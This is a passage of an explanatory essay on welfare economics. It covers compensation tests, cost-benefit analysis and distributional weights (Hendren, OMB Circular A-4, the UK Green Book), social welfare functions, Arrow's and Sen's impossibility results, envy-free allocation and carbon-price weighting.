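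Scitovsky's test rejects both moves and leaves A and B unranked. That removes the direct contradiction, but the test can still go round in a circle when there are three states. Suppose one transfer is possible in each:

| State | Utilities without the transfer | Utilities with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5) | (6, 2) |
| B | (3, 3) | (2, 6) |
| C | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |

The test ranks B above A, because the transfer in B would produce (2, 6), which both people prefer to A's (1, 5), while nothing available in A is better for both than B's (3, 3). It ranks C above B, because the transfer in C would produce (4, 4), which is better for both than B's (3, 3), while nothing available in B is better for both than C's (5, 1). But it also ranks A above C, because the transfer in A would produce (6, 2), which is better for both than C's (5, 1), while nothing available in C is better for both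 than A's (1, 5).

### Compensation that never arrives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this inconsistency as one of two basic flaws in the tests. The other flaw is ethical. If the winners compensate the losers, everyone gains, and the Pareto criterion is enough to approve the policy and the payments together. If they don't, it is "a meager consolation" to the losers that someone could have paid them.

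Hicks replied in 1941 that if a community adopted every change that passed the test, different people would lose each time, and almost everyone would probably be better off in the end.

Suppose each policy gives £200 to half the population and costs the other half £100, and chance alone decides who gains. After 100 such policies, the average person is £5,000 better off, and fewer than one person in 2,000 has lost overall. But someone with less than a one-in-three chance of winning each time can expect to lose overall. If the same people lose every time, 100 policies cost each of them £10,000.

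The reply therefore holds only if losses are spread around and no single loss is too large for later gains to make up. American trade with China is a good test, because imports grew quickly and economists have studied both the winners and the losers.

Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimate that trade with China lowered prices enough to benefit American consumers by about $400,000 for each job it displaced. Prices fell more for the kinds of products that people on low incomes buy. Few displaced workers could have expected to earn $400,000 more by keeping their jobs, so consumers could probably have compensated them and still been much better off.

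The winners from US trade with China mostly did not compensate the losers. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US local labour markets with different exposure to Chinese imports. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, provided 23 cents of that $58. Much of the rest came from medical, retirement and disability benefits, which Congress did not design as compensation for trade.

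The losses also fell repeatedly on the same people. Autor and his colleagues, working with Jae Song, followed individual workers from 1992 to 2007. Workers in industries with high exposure to Chinese imports earned nearly half a year's pay less over the whole period than similar workers in industries with low exposure. High earners could usually move to another employer without losing much, while low earners lost more and often moved to jobs that were also exposed to trade.

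Compensation was possible in practice. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, and Benjamin Hyman found that workers who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers whose applications failed. But the programme reached few of the people who lost, and its authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022. Hicks may have been right about the typical household, which bought cheaper goods and kept its income, but the evidence is against him for low-paid factory workers.

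### Adding up willingness to pay

Cost–benefit analysis turns the compensation test into a calculation. An analyst estimates the most each winner would pay for a policy and the least each loser would accept as compensation for it, then subtracts the losers' total from the winners'. If the result is positive, the winners could in principle compensate the losers, at least when the policy is too small to change prices much. The US government has made a version of this standard practice. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), the White House budget office's guide for regulators, quotes an executive order that directs agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs.

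A city that chooses parks by willingness to pay favours rich neighbourhoods, and the same bias can decide who has to put up with a nuisance. Suppose an airport has to send its planes over one of two districts, each with 1,000 households. Household income is $40,000 a year in the poorer district and $160,000 in the richer one. The noise would disturb everyone equally, but poorer households would pay $150 a year to avoid it and richer ones $600, the same share of their income.

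By this measure, the noise does $150,000 of damage over the poorer district and $600,000 over the richer one. Cost–benefit analysis therefore favors flying the planes over the poorer district, for a net benefit of $450,000. If the two districts swapped incomes, the analysis would favor the opposite route, even though the noise would be just as unpleasant in either district.

The choice is easy to defend if the poorer households are compensated. Each richer household could pay $300 a year to a poorer one, and both would prefer that to having the planes fly over the richer district. Without compensation, the poorer households get the noise because they are poor, while the richer ones pay nothing for the quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that specialists have criticised such calculations since the 1950s, but that analysts and economists who study industry and international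 trade still commonly use them.

Agencies reduce the bias when they use an average value for everyone. American and British regulators generally value preventing a death at the same amount whether the people at risk are rich or poor. If the airport used the average of $375 for every household, the two routes would tie. But average values can hurt poorer people who have to pay for the benefit themselves. Suppose a rule required every household to spend $300 a year on soundproofing that kept out all the noise. The rule would pass at the average value, and each poorer household would have to pay $300 for something worth $150 to it.

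### What it costs to compensate through taxes

Economists who simply add up willingness to pay also assume that delivering a dollar of compensation costs a dollar. Hicks warned in 1939 that almost any practical way of compensating people, such as changing their taxes, would affect production, and that economists would have to allow for the loss. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren 2020) shows how to do this when compensation goes through the income tax. It builds on work by Kaplow and others who had proposed using that tax to offset a policy's distributional effects.

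Hendren starts with what it costs the government to give $1 to each person who earns about *y* dollars:

*g*(*y*) = 1 + *FE*(*y*)

The 1 is the dollar itself. *FE*(*y*), the *fiscal externality*, is the revenue the government loses because people change how much they earn. It is negative if revenue rises.

Suppose the government cuts taxes only for people who earn about $30,000. Some people who earn a little more will work less to qualify, and will pay less tax. Some who earn a little less will work more, and will usually pay more. The net effect on tax revenue depends on how many people are on each side and how strongly they respond. Hendren measured the distribution of incomes from all US income tax returns for 2012 and took the responses from earlier research. He estimated that these changes in work cost the government money if the tax cut goes to people earning less than about $43,000,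 and bring money in if it goes to people earning more. Expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit for low earners also costs about 9 per cent more because a more generous credit persuades some people to take a job and claim it.

On his main estimates, a dollar of tax relief costs the government about $1.15 at the bottom of the income distribution and $0.65 at the top. If the government took a dollar from the poorest people, it could therefore give the richest about $1.77 (1.15/0.65). If it took a dollar from the richest, it could give the poorest only about $0.57.

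An analyst can use these costs as weights by adding up *s*(*y*) × *g*(*y*) instead of *s*(*y*) alone. Here *s*(*y*) is what people with income *y* would pay for a policy or, if the policy hurts them, minus the compensation they would need.

Suppose a policy is worth $1.50 to a rich person and costs a poor person $1. The simple sum is a gain of 50 cents. But taxing away the rich person's $1.50 would raise only about 98 cents, and giving the poor person $1 would cost $1.15, so the winner can't compensate the loser through taxes. Weighting the gain and the loss by these tax costs gives a net loss of about 17 cents. If the government wanted to help the rich person at the poor person's expense, it could do better by changing the tax schedule, which would give the rich person $1.77 for the same $1 loss to the poor person.

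With the weights, a policy can also be worthwhile when its dollar losses exceed its dollar gains. If a policy gives a poor person $1 and costs a rich person $1.50, the simple sum is a loss of 50 cents. But taxing the rich person to provide the same benefit would cost $1.77, so the policy is a cheaper way to help the poor person.

The weights measure efficiency and do not express a view of justice. Surplus to the poorest people counts 1.77 times as much as surplus to the richest because it is expensive to replace through taxes. Someone who thought a dollar did everyone equal good would still have a reason to use the weights. Economists call them *inverse-optimum weights* because they are also the values a government would have to hold to consider the existing tax schedule ideal. But as Hendren (2019) stresses in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, an earlier draft, a person can reject those values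 and still use the weights to look for possible Pareto improvements.

One estimate for France puts the weight on the highest incomes close to zero, because cutting top tax rates would nearly pay for itself. That weight reflects how French taxpayers respond to a tax cut, not how much the welfare of rich people matters.

Hendren also used the weights to adjust figures for economic growth. Average US household income rose by about $18,300 after inflation between 1979 and 2012, but incomes at the top grew fastest. He estimates that the increase would have been about $15,000 if the government had used taxes to spread the gains equally. Average income was also about $2,000 higher in the United States than in Austria or the Netherlands, but if the United States had used taxes to match either country's distribution, people at every income level would have been worse off than their counterparts there.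 These comparisons are less certain than the weights, because the cost of redistributing another dollar changes as taxes change, and the weights are accurate only for small changes.

Hendren's method shares a limit with Kaplow's, because an income tax can't separate winners from losers who earn the same. Suppose most people who earn $40,000 gain $500 from cheaper imports, but a few lose $10,000 because a factory closes. Hendren shows that a strict version of Kaldor's test has to use the worst result at each income. To make sure nobody lost, the government would have to give $10,000 to everyone who earned $40,000, including those who gained. A programme for displaced workers can target its payments better, but only if it can identify those workers.

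The weights do not resolve the ethical dilemma either. They show whether the government could pay for compensation, but Hendren acknowledges that the appeal to the Pareto principle arguably works only if the government actually compensates the losers.

### Distributional weights in official guidance

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave American agencies a different set of weights. These rest on the judgement that an extra dollar does a poorer person more good, so they are welfare weights in the ethical sense. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, gives the formula:

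weight = (group's median income / US median income)^−1.4

The 1.4 describes how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. A dollar gets a weight of 2.64 for a group with half the national median income and 0.38 for a group with twice the median. These weights apply to the two districts near the airport if the national median is $80,000. The table shows the damage per household under each method, using the widest gap Hendren found.

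| Weights | Planes over poorer district | Planes over richer district | Less damaging route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | $600 | Poorer district |
| Hendren's, at their widest | $173 | $390 | Poorer district |
| OMB's in 2023 | $396 | $227 | Richer district |

The result depends heavily on the value of 1.4. At 1, the damage would be $300 on either route, and at any lower value the planes would again fly over the poorer district.

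The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights of this kind by arguing that a dollar of benefit should represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. This is close to Pigou's argument for transfers, and critics have answered it much as Robbins answered Pigou. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, argues that the case for diminishing marginal utility rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, and that even if marginal utility diminishes for one person, the same need not hold between people. Viscusi complains that OMB put the formula in footnotes although it was a "stark departure" from earlier practice.

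Cordes, who reviewed a draft of the guidance for OMB, also objects to combining efficiency and fairness in one number. He wants agencies to report the unweighted result, show separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to decision-makers and the political process. If agencies do use weights, he wants them to publish the unweighted result first.

Publishing both the weighted and unweighted results is sensible, since readers can then see when the weights change the conclusion, as they do in the airport case. But Cordes treats the unweighted sum as the test of whether a regulation is efficient, and Hendren's work suggests that it is the wrong test even of efficiency when compensation has to go through taxes. Leaving out weights is also a choice, because it gives everyone's dollar a weight of 1.

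Agencies also have to find out who gains and who loses before they can weight those gains and losses. A rule that makes manufacturers cut carbon emissions may cost their shareholders money, but the firms may pass the cost on to workers through lower wages or to customers through higher prices. Cordes thinks many agencies would need new expertise to trace such effects.

The weights had little time to influence policy, and *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes them as optional. The new guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). In April,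 OMB's director also restored the 1992 version of its companion guidance on federal programmes, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). The 2003 circular asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately, as Cordes prefers.

The same presidential order revived a 2018 agreement on White House review of tax regulations, where an unweighted sum of gains and losses is least informative. If a tax rule takes $1 from one person and gives it to another, the gain and loss cancel, leaving only the effect on behaviour and administrative costs. Speck (2026) reports in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want tax and transfer rules exempted from the required analysis, which they argue gives no useful guidance for many such rules.

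Britain's Treasury allows distributional weights in its *Green Book*, the guide government departments use to appraise projects. The 2022 edition uses 1.3 where OMB used 1.4, so a pound to someone with half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound to someone with the median income. With that weighting, the planes would also go over the richer district. The guide advises caution because the right value is uncertain, and asks analysts to show results with and without the weights. A Treasury review in June 2025 promised a simpler edition for 2026, with more attention to how a group of projects affects a particular place.

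## What must be added to rank distributions

When Britain's Treasury lets analysts count a poorer person's pound for more, it adds a judgement that the Pareto criterion leaves out. Economists express such judgements with a *social welfare function*, a rule that ranks outcomes by combining the welfare of everyone in them. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in the 1940s. The usual formula is:

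*W*(*U*₁(*x*), *U*₂(*x*), …, *U*ₙ(*x*))

Here *x* is an outcome, *U*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s utility in it, and *W* combines everyone's utilities into a single number. The outcome with the largest number is best. If *W* rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, the best feasible outcome is always efficient. Unlike the Pareto criterion, *W* also ranks two outcomes when moving from one to the other helps some people and hurts others.

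Someone has to choose the social welfare function *W*. Samuelson thought economists could legitimately work out the consequences of a value judgement whether or not they shared it. Hockett points out that people's preferences can't settle which judgement to use, or even whose preferences to include. For example, most social welfare functions leave out animals, which is already a decision about whose preferences count.

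### Adding up scores

The simplest way to rank distributions is to add up everyone's utilities, but ordinal utilities don't have a meaningful sum. The table shows three ways of scoring the same efficient divisions of 12 loaves and 12 fish. The first multiplies each person's loaves by their fish, the second takes the square root of that score, and the third takes its natural logarithm. All three rank the bundles in the same order.

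| Ana's bundle | Ben's bundle | Sum of scores | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 72 | 12 | 7.17 |
| (9, 9) | (3, 3) | 90 | 12 | 6.59 |
| (12, 12) | (0, 0) | 144 | 12 | Below any number |

Giving one person everything is best under the original scores, every efficient division is equally good under the square roots, and equal shares are best under the logarithms. The set of efficient allocations is the same in all three cases because it depends only on how each person ranks the allocations.

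Choices between gambles could narrow this down. Suppose Ana would just as soon have six loaves and six fish for certain as toss a coin for 12 of each or nothing. On the standard theory of choice under risk, going from nothing to six of each matters as much to her as going from six to 12. Only the square roots fit this. Economists call a measure that records the relative sizes of a person's own gains *cardinal*. But multiplying all of Ben's square roots by ten would fit his gambles equally well, and the sum would then be largest if he had everything. To add welfare across people, someone has to judge how Ana's gains compare with Ben's.

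### Three rules and three points on the frontier

Suppose an observer could compare Ana's welfare with Ben's. Ben has an illness that makes everything less enjoyable, so he gets half as much welfare as Ana from the same bundle. If each person has as many fish as loaves, Ana's welfare is twice the square root of her number of loaves, and Ben's is the square root of his. Three well-known rules then lead to three different efficient allocations.

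| Rule | Loaves and fish for Ana | Loaves and fish for Ben | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 9.6 of each | 2.4 of each | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Priority to the worse off | 6 of each | 6 of each | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Maximin | 2.4 of each | 9.6 of each | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Maximizing the utilitarian sum means giving goods to whoever gets more welfare from them, until a little more would benefit each person equally. Sen objects that this gives a smaller share to someone who is bad at turning income into welfare, for instance because of a disability, even though that person is already worse off.

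Priority rules give more weight to a gain when it goes to someone with less welfare. This version adds the logarithms of people's welfare, so doubling one person's welfare counts as much as doubling another's. Other versions give stronger or weaker priority, forming a continuous range between the sum and *maximin*, which ranks distributions by the welfare of the worst-off person. In this example, maximin gives Ben goods until he is as well off as Ana.

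Maximin can fail to rank a Pareto improvement higher. If three people's welfare rises from 1, 2 and 5 to 1, 3 and 6, the lowest level is unchanged, so maximin ranks the two outcomes equally. A refinement called *leximin* breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst-off people, and so ranks the second outcome higher.

The rules also require different information. The sum requires comparing people's gains and losses, but not knowing who is better off overall. Maximin requires knowing only who is worse off. Adding logarithms requires a meaningful zero, because the result depends on proportional changes in welfare, such as doubling, which make no sense without one.

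John Harsanyi gave two arguments for ranking distributions by the sum of utilities. In the first, an impartial observer has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. By the usual theory of choice under risk, the observer should prefer the society with the highest average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that the observer's utility also reflects an attitude to risk. A very cautious observer would worry mainly about becoming the worst-off person, and so would follow a rule close to maximin.

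Harsanyi's second argument is a theorem about a social planner who respects unanimous preferences between risky options. If the planner and everyone else follow standard expected-utility theory, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Peter Diamond objected that this gives no value to fair chances. If a planner has one dose of medicine and doesn't mind whether Ana or Ben gets it, the theorem implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving Ana the dose. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so the planner still has to compare Ana's gains with Ben's.

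### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow investigated whether any reasonable rule could rank outcomes using only each person's own ranking of them. He imposed four conditions, given here in their later form:

- The rule works for any preferences people might have, and always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two.
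- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three outcomes and a finite number of people greater than one.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal vote on how to share 12 loaves. They get 6, 4 and 2 under plan X, 2, 6 and 4 under plan Y, and 4, 2 and 6 under plan Z. Ben and Cal vote for Y over X, Ana and Cal vote for Z over Y, and Ana and Ben vote for X over Z. All three plans are efficient, but majority voting cannot rank them because each loses to another. Majority voting does give consistent results for some patterns of preferences, for example when each voter wants the policy closest to their own position between left and right. Sen notes that it is especially unreliable when people divide a cake and each cares only about their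 own slice.

Sen's Pareto-extension rule also fails the first condition, because its ties don't carry over.

Sen argues that Arrow's conditions exclude the information needed to judge distributions. Arrow accepted the view of his time that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Suppose a policy would take a loaf from Ana and give it to Ben. A rule that meets Arrow's conditions can use the fact that Ana opposes the policy and Ben supports it, but not the fact that Ana has 11 loaves and Ben has one. It therefore has to give the same answer if Ana is the one who has almost nothing.

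Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result holds even with cardinal utility, which shows the relative sizes of each person's own gains, as long as economists can't compare people. If they can tell who is worse off, even without measuring by how much, they can avoid the result, because leximin then satisfies the rest of Arrow's conditions.

Comparisons of welfare between people don't have to be exact. In Sen's example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put everyone's welfare on one precise scale. Rough comparisons like this leave some outcomes unranked but rank many others.

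Comparisons between people can be based on something other than feelings, which were the target of Robbins's objection. Sen prefers to compare people's *capabilities*, meaning their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. In a survey of Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while widowers complained of it a great deal. Because people adapt to hardship, Sen wants researchers to look also at evidence such as nutrition, illness, literacy and mortality, which observers can check in a way they can't check feelings. How much literacy matters compared with health is still an ethical question, but people can discuss it openly.

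### Fairness without comparing utilities

Another way to escape Arrow's theorem is to drop the condition that the social ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two. Economists can then judge fairness from each person's preferences over other bundles, without comparing people's utilities.

An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another person's bundle than their own. If Ana has (9, 9) and Ben has (3, 3), the allocation is not envy-free because Ben would prefer Ana's bundle, even if he doesn't resent her or know she exists. Equal shares are always envy-free, but they are often inefficient when people have different tastes.

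Letting people trade from equal shares can solve this problem. Suppose Ana now likes bread more and ranks bundles by loaves × loaves × fish, while Ben likes fish more and ranks them by loaves × fish × fish. Each starts with (6, 6), which both score at 216. At a price of one fish per loaf, Ana trades to (8, 4) and Ben to (4, 8). Each scores their own bundle at 256 and the other's at 128. Neither envies the other, because they had the same budget and each could have bought the other's bundle. The result is also efficient, by the first welfare theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hal Varian showed in 1976 that when there are enough people with sufficiently varied tastes, trade from equal shares is the only way to reach an outcome that is both efficient and free of envy.

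Skills are harder to share out than goods, and in 1974 Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed that an economy where people's skills differ may have no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free. Suppose Ana and Ben can each work up to ten hours. Ana produces £20 an hour and needs £15 to make an hour's work worthwhile. Ben produces £5 an hour and needs £10. As long as both have money to spend, efficiency requires Ana to work all ten hours and Ben not to work at all. Ana will envy Ben's leisure unless she has at least £150 more than he does, but Ben will envy Ana if she has over £100 more. Any division of the £200 she produces therefore leaves at least one of them envious.

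The difficulty arises because the no-envy test combines two principles. People with the same tastes should end up equally well off, whatever their skills, and people with the same skills should not envy one another, whatever their tastes. When skills and tastes both vary, there may be no efficient allocation that satisfies both principles.

The farm that turned fish into bread made someone worse off, and progress can do this even when people trade from equal shares. Suppose Ana and Ben discover that bread makes good bait, and one loaf can catch two extra fish. A loaf then trades for two fish. Ben sells bread and moves to (3, 12), which raises his score from 256 to 432. Ana can no longer get (8, 4) by trading. She keeps (6, 6), and her score falls from 256 to 216.

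Pazner and Schmeidler proposed an alternative, *egalitarian equivalence*. In its simplest form, it requires everyone to find their own bundle exactly as good as the same reference bundle. Before the discovery, trade leaves Ana and Ben each as well off as they would be with about 6.35 loaves and 6.35 fish. Afterwards, the economy could make each of them as well off as they would be with about 6.7 loaves and 6.7 fish, so both would gain.

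Bergson and Samuelson held that an economist could build a social welfare function from ordinal preferences and principles of fairness alone. Many economists thought Arrow's theorem had proved them wrong, but Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) argued against that view. The example of Ana and Ben suggests that such a function is possible. It could assign each person the number n for which they would like n loaves and n fish as much as their own bundle, then rank allocations by the smaller of the two numbers. The calculation uses only Ana's and Ben's rankings of bundles.

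The calculation still depends on an ethical choice. If the reference bundles had three loaves for every fish, (8, 4) would be worth only about 3.1 such bundles to Ana and (4, 8) about 4.4 to Ben, so she would count as worse off than him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Bergson and Samuelson's logic but says they never specified which principles of fairness should guide such choices.

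### When liberty conflicts with the Pareto principle

Not every reasonable value can be added to the Pareto criterion and used only where the criterion gives no ranking. Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a small amount of personal liberty can contradict the criterion.

His example involves two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Later writers call them Prude and Lewd.

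| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude dislikes such books but would rather read this one himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but according to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), he would like corrupting Prude even more. Suppose each man's own preference should decide whether he reads the book or nobody does.

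1. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself. Respecting his liberty makes "nobody reads it" better than "Prude reads it".
2. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it. Respecting his liberty makes "Lewd reads it" better than "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle makes "Prude reads it" better.

These judgements form a circle, so every outcome is worse than one of the others. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy the Pareto principle for all possible preferences, give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each, and always identify a best outcome.

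Some critics thought Sen had misdescribed liberty. In a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen noted that Hillinger and Lapham didn't dispute his theorem but denied that his condition captured liberalism. Others argued that a right is a power to choose, not a claim about which outcome is better. On that view, Prude and Lewd both exercise their rights when Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. But both would still prefer that Prude read it instead, just as the two farmers who used Toxic Tide would both have preferred integrated pest control. Treating rights as powers therefore explains what will happen but doesn't remove the conflict with efficiency.

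The men could sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. If people may trade their rights, this seems to satisfy both liberty and efficiency. However, Prude would then have a reason to pretend to read, and Lewd would have to supervise him. A liberal might reasonably dislike a world in which people made and enforced many contracts of that kind.

Another solution is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. Prude would then prefer not to read the book, Lewd would prefer to read it, and these preferences would not conflict. But this gives up the usual Pareto principle, which counts all of a person's preferences.

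Sen answers that liberty and unanimous preference limit each other, and that people have to decide which matters more in a given case. Comparing Prude's welfare with Lewd's wouldn't help, because a man's claim to choose his own reading doesn't depend on how strongly others feel about it. It may help to find out what the men think should count, since Lewd may want Prude to read the book and still believe that society should ignore that wish.

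That seems the most convincing answer, since the example depends on both men caring more about the other's reading than about their own. Liberty and efficiency can coexist when such preferences are weak. But in many religious and sexual matters the preferences are strong, and people often value a right most because it protects them from those preferences. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, notes that economists who study law normally assume that any reasonable idea of social welfare respects the Pareto principle. The example is a reason to doubt that assumption.

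### When equality conflicts with it

Equality can also clash with the Pareto principle when measured by the goods people have. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, consider the modest principle that if one person has at least as much of every good as another, and more of some, then moving goods from the first to the second doesn't make things worse, provided the first still has at least as much of every good as the second.

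The principle causes no trouble when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose instead that Ana values a loaf as much as two fish and Ben values a fish as much as two loaves. Ana's score counts two points for each loaf she has and one for each fish, while Ben's counts one point for each loaf he has and two for each fish.

| Allocation | Ana's bundle | Ben's bundle | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
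| P | (10, 4) | (10, 4) | 24 | 18 |
| Q | (10, 2) | (10, 6) | 22 | 22 |
| R | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 21 | 21 |
| S | (9, 7) | (5, 7) | 25 | 19 |

Moving two fish from Ben to Ana turns Q into P, so the equality principle makes P at least as good as Q. Both people prefer Q to R. Moving two loaves from Ana to Ben turns S into R, so by the same principle R is at least as good as S. But both people prefer S to P, so the rankings form a cycle.

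Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that this conflict can arise whenever at least two people have different preferences. Giving one principle priority, and using the other only when the first gives no answer, doesn't remove it. Comparing only allocations of the same total stock removes it when there are just two people, but with three or more, circles appear even then. The circle above needs two different stocks, since P and Q contain 20 loaves and 8 fish while R and S contain 14 of each.

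In this example, the equality principle seems to be the one to give up. Ana and Ben have identical bundles in P, but Ben has a lot of bread that he doesn't much want. Ana finds her bundle in P as good as 8 loaves and 8 fish, while Ben finds his only as good as 6 of each. In Q, both find their bundles as good as about 7.3 of each. Judged by what people want, the transfer from Q to P therefore creates inequality. Ranking the four allocations by the lower of the two people's numbers puts Q first, then R, S and P, which agrees with the Pareto principle throughout.

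Fleurbaey and Trannoy similarly suggest ranking allocations by a measure that takes preferences into account. They would still compare goods directly when nobody knows people's preferences reliably, or when those preferences shouldn't count. As an example of preferences that shouldn't count, they give the black market in kidneys. It shows how little poor people will accept for a kidney and how much rich people will pay, but most of us wouldn't want a judgement of social welfare to rely on those preferences.

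### Choosing weights directly

Applied economists rarely write down a complete social welfare function. They often need only *welfare weights*, the social value of one more dollar for each person. In the usual approach, these weights come from a social welfare function, but in 2016 Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed choosing them directly and using them to evaluate small changes in taxes.

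Suppose a higher tax would take $100 from people with high incomes if nobody changed their behaviour. They respond by earning less, so the government collects only $70, which it gives to people with low incomes. If everyone's dollars have equal weight, the reform loses $30. If a high earner's dollar has a weight of 0.5 and a low earner's has a weight of 1, the loss counts as 50 and the gain as 70, so the reform is worthwhile. It breaks even when the weight for high earners is 0.7. A tax system is the best available, at least compared with small changes to it, when no such reform would produce a weighted gain.

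The weights can reflect ideas of fairness that a function of utilities alone leaves out. Someone who cares only about poverty could give a weight of zero to everyone above the poverty line. Someone who thinks benefits should go to people who can't work could give less weight to recipients who would have found a job without benefits. As long as no weight is negative, the method never rejects a small reform that helps some people and harms nobody. But weights chosen for small reforms don't always combine into a consistent ranking of whole tax systems, so a series of approved reforms may lead back to the original system.

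Climate policy is an example of how much the weights can matter. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) compares two sets of weights in RICE, a regional model of the world widely used to estimate the best price for carbon emissions. Such models usually use *Negishi weights*, which give more weight to the welfare of people in richer countries. If an extra dollar does a poor person ten times as much good as it does a rich person, Negishi weights count the rich person's welfare ten times as much, so the dollar counts the same for both.

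Climate modellers had practical reasons for using Negishi weights. If everyone's welfare counted equally, the optimal policy in their models would include huge transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which seemed politically unrealistic. Negishi weights remove any reason for those transfers and lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. Critics reply that the models are inconsistent, because an extra dollar counts for less when it goes to a richer generation but not when it goes to a richer country.

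Lang replaces the Negishi weights with utilitarian ones, which count everyone's welfare equally within each period, and still rules out transfers between countries. If the carbon price must be the same everywhere, the best price for 2025 rises by about 15 per cent. If prices can differ, they are higher in rich countries and lower in poor ones, and total emissions over time are 21 per cent lower than with Negishi weights.

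Giving poor countries more weight might have lowered the uniform carbon price, because cutting emissions is also expensive for them. Lang proves that utilitarian weights raise the price only if poorer countries want a higher price than richer ones. In the model, Africa wants the highest price of any region, more than twice what the United States wants, because an extra ton of carbon harms it most and its population is growing fastest.

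Under some simplifying assumptions, the best uniform price is an average of the prices that different countries want. Countries count roughly in proportion to their wealth under Negishi weights, which Lang compares to "one dollar, one vote", and roughly in proportion to their population under utilitarian weights. Suppose rich countries want a price of $50 and have 80 per cent of the world's wealth but 20 per cent of its people, while poor countries want $110. The average is then $62 with Negishi weights and $98 with utilitarian weights.

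The exact percentages depend on the model's estimates of climate damage, how much it discounts the future, and the absence of transfers between countries. Earlier work that Lang cites shows that if countries could make unlimited lump-sum payments to one another, a uniform price would be best even for someone who cared about inequality. Without those payments, a uniform price minimizes the monetary cost of cutting emissions but not the loss of welfare, since giving up a dollar is a greater sacrifice in a poor country.
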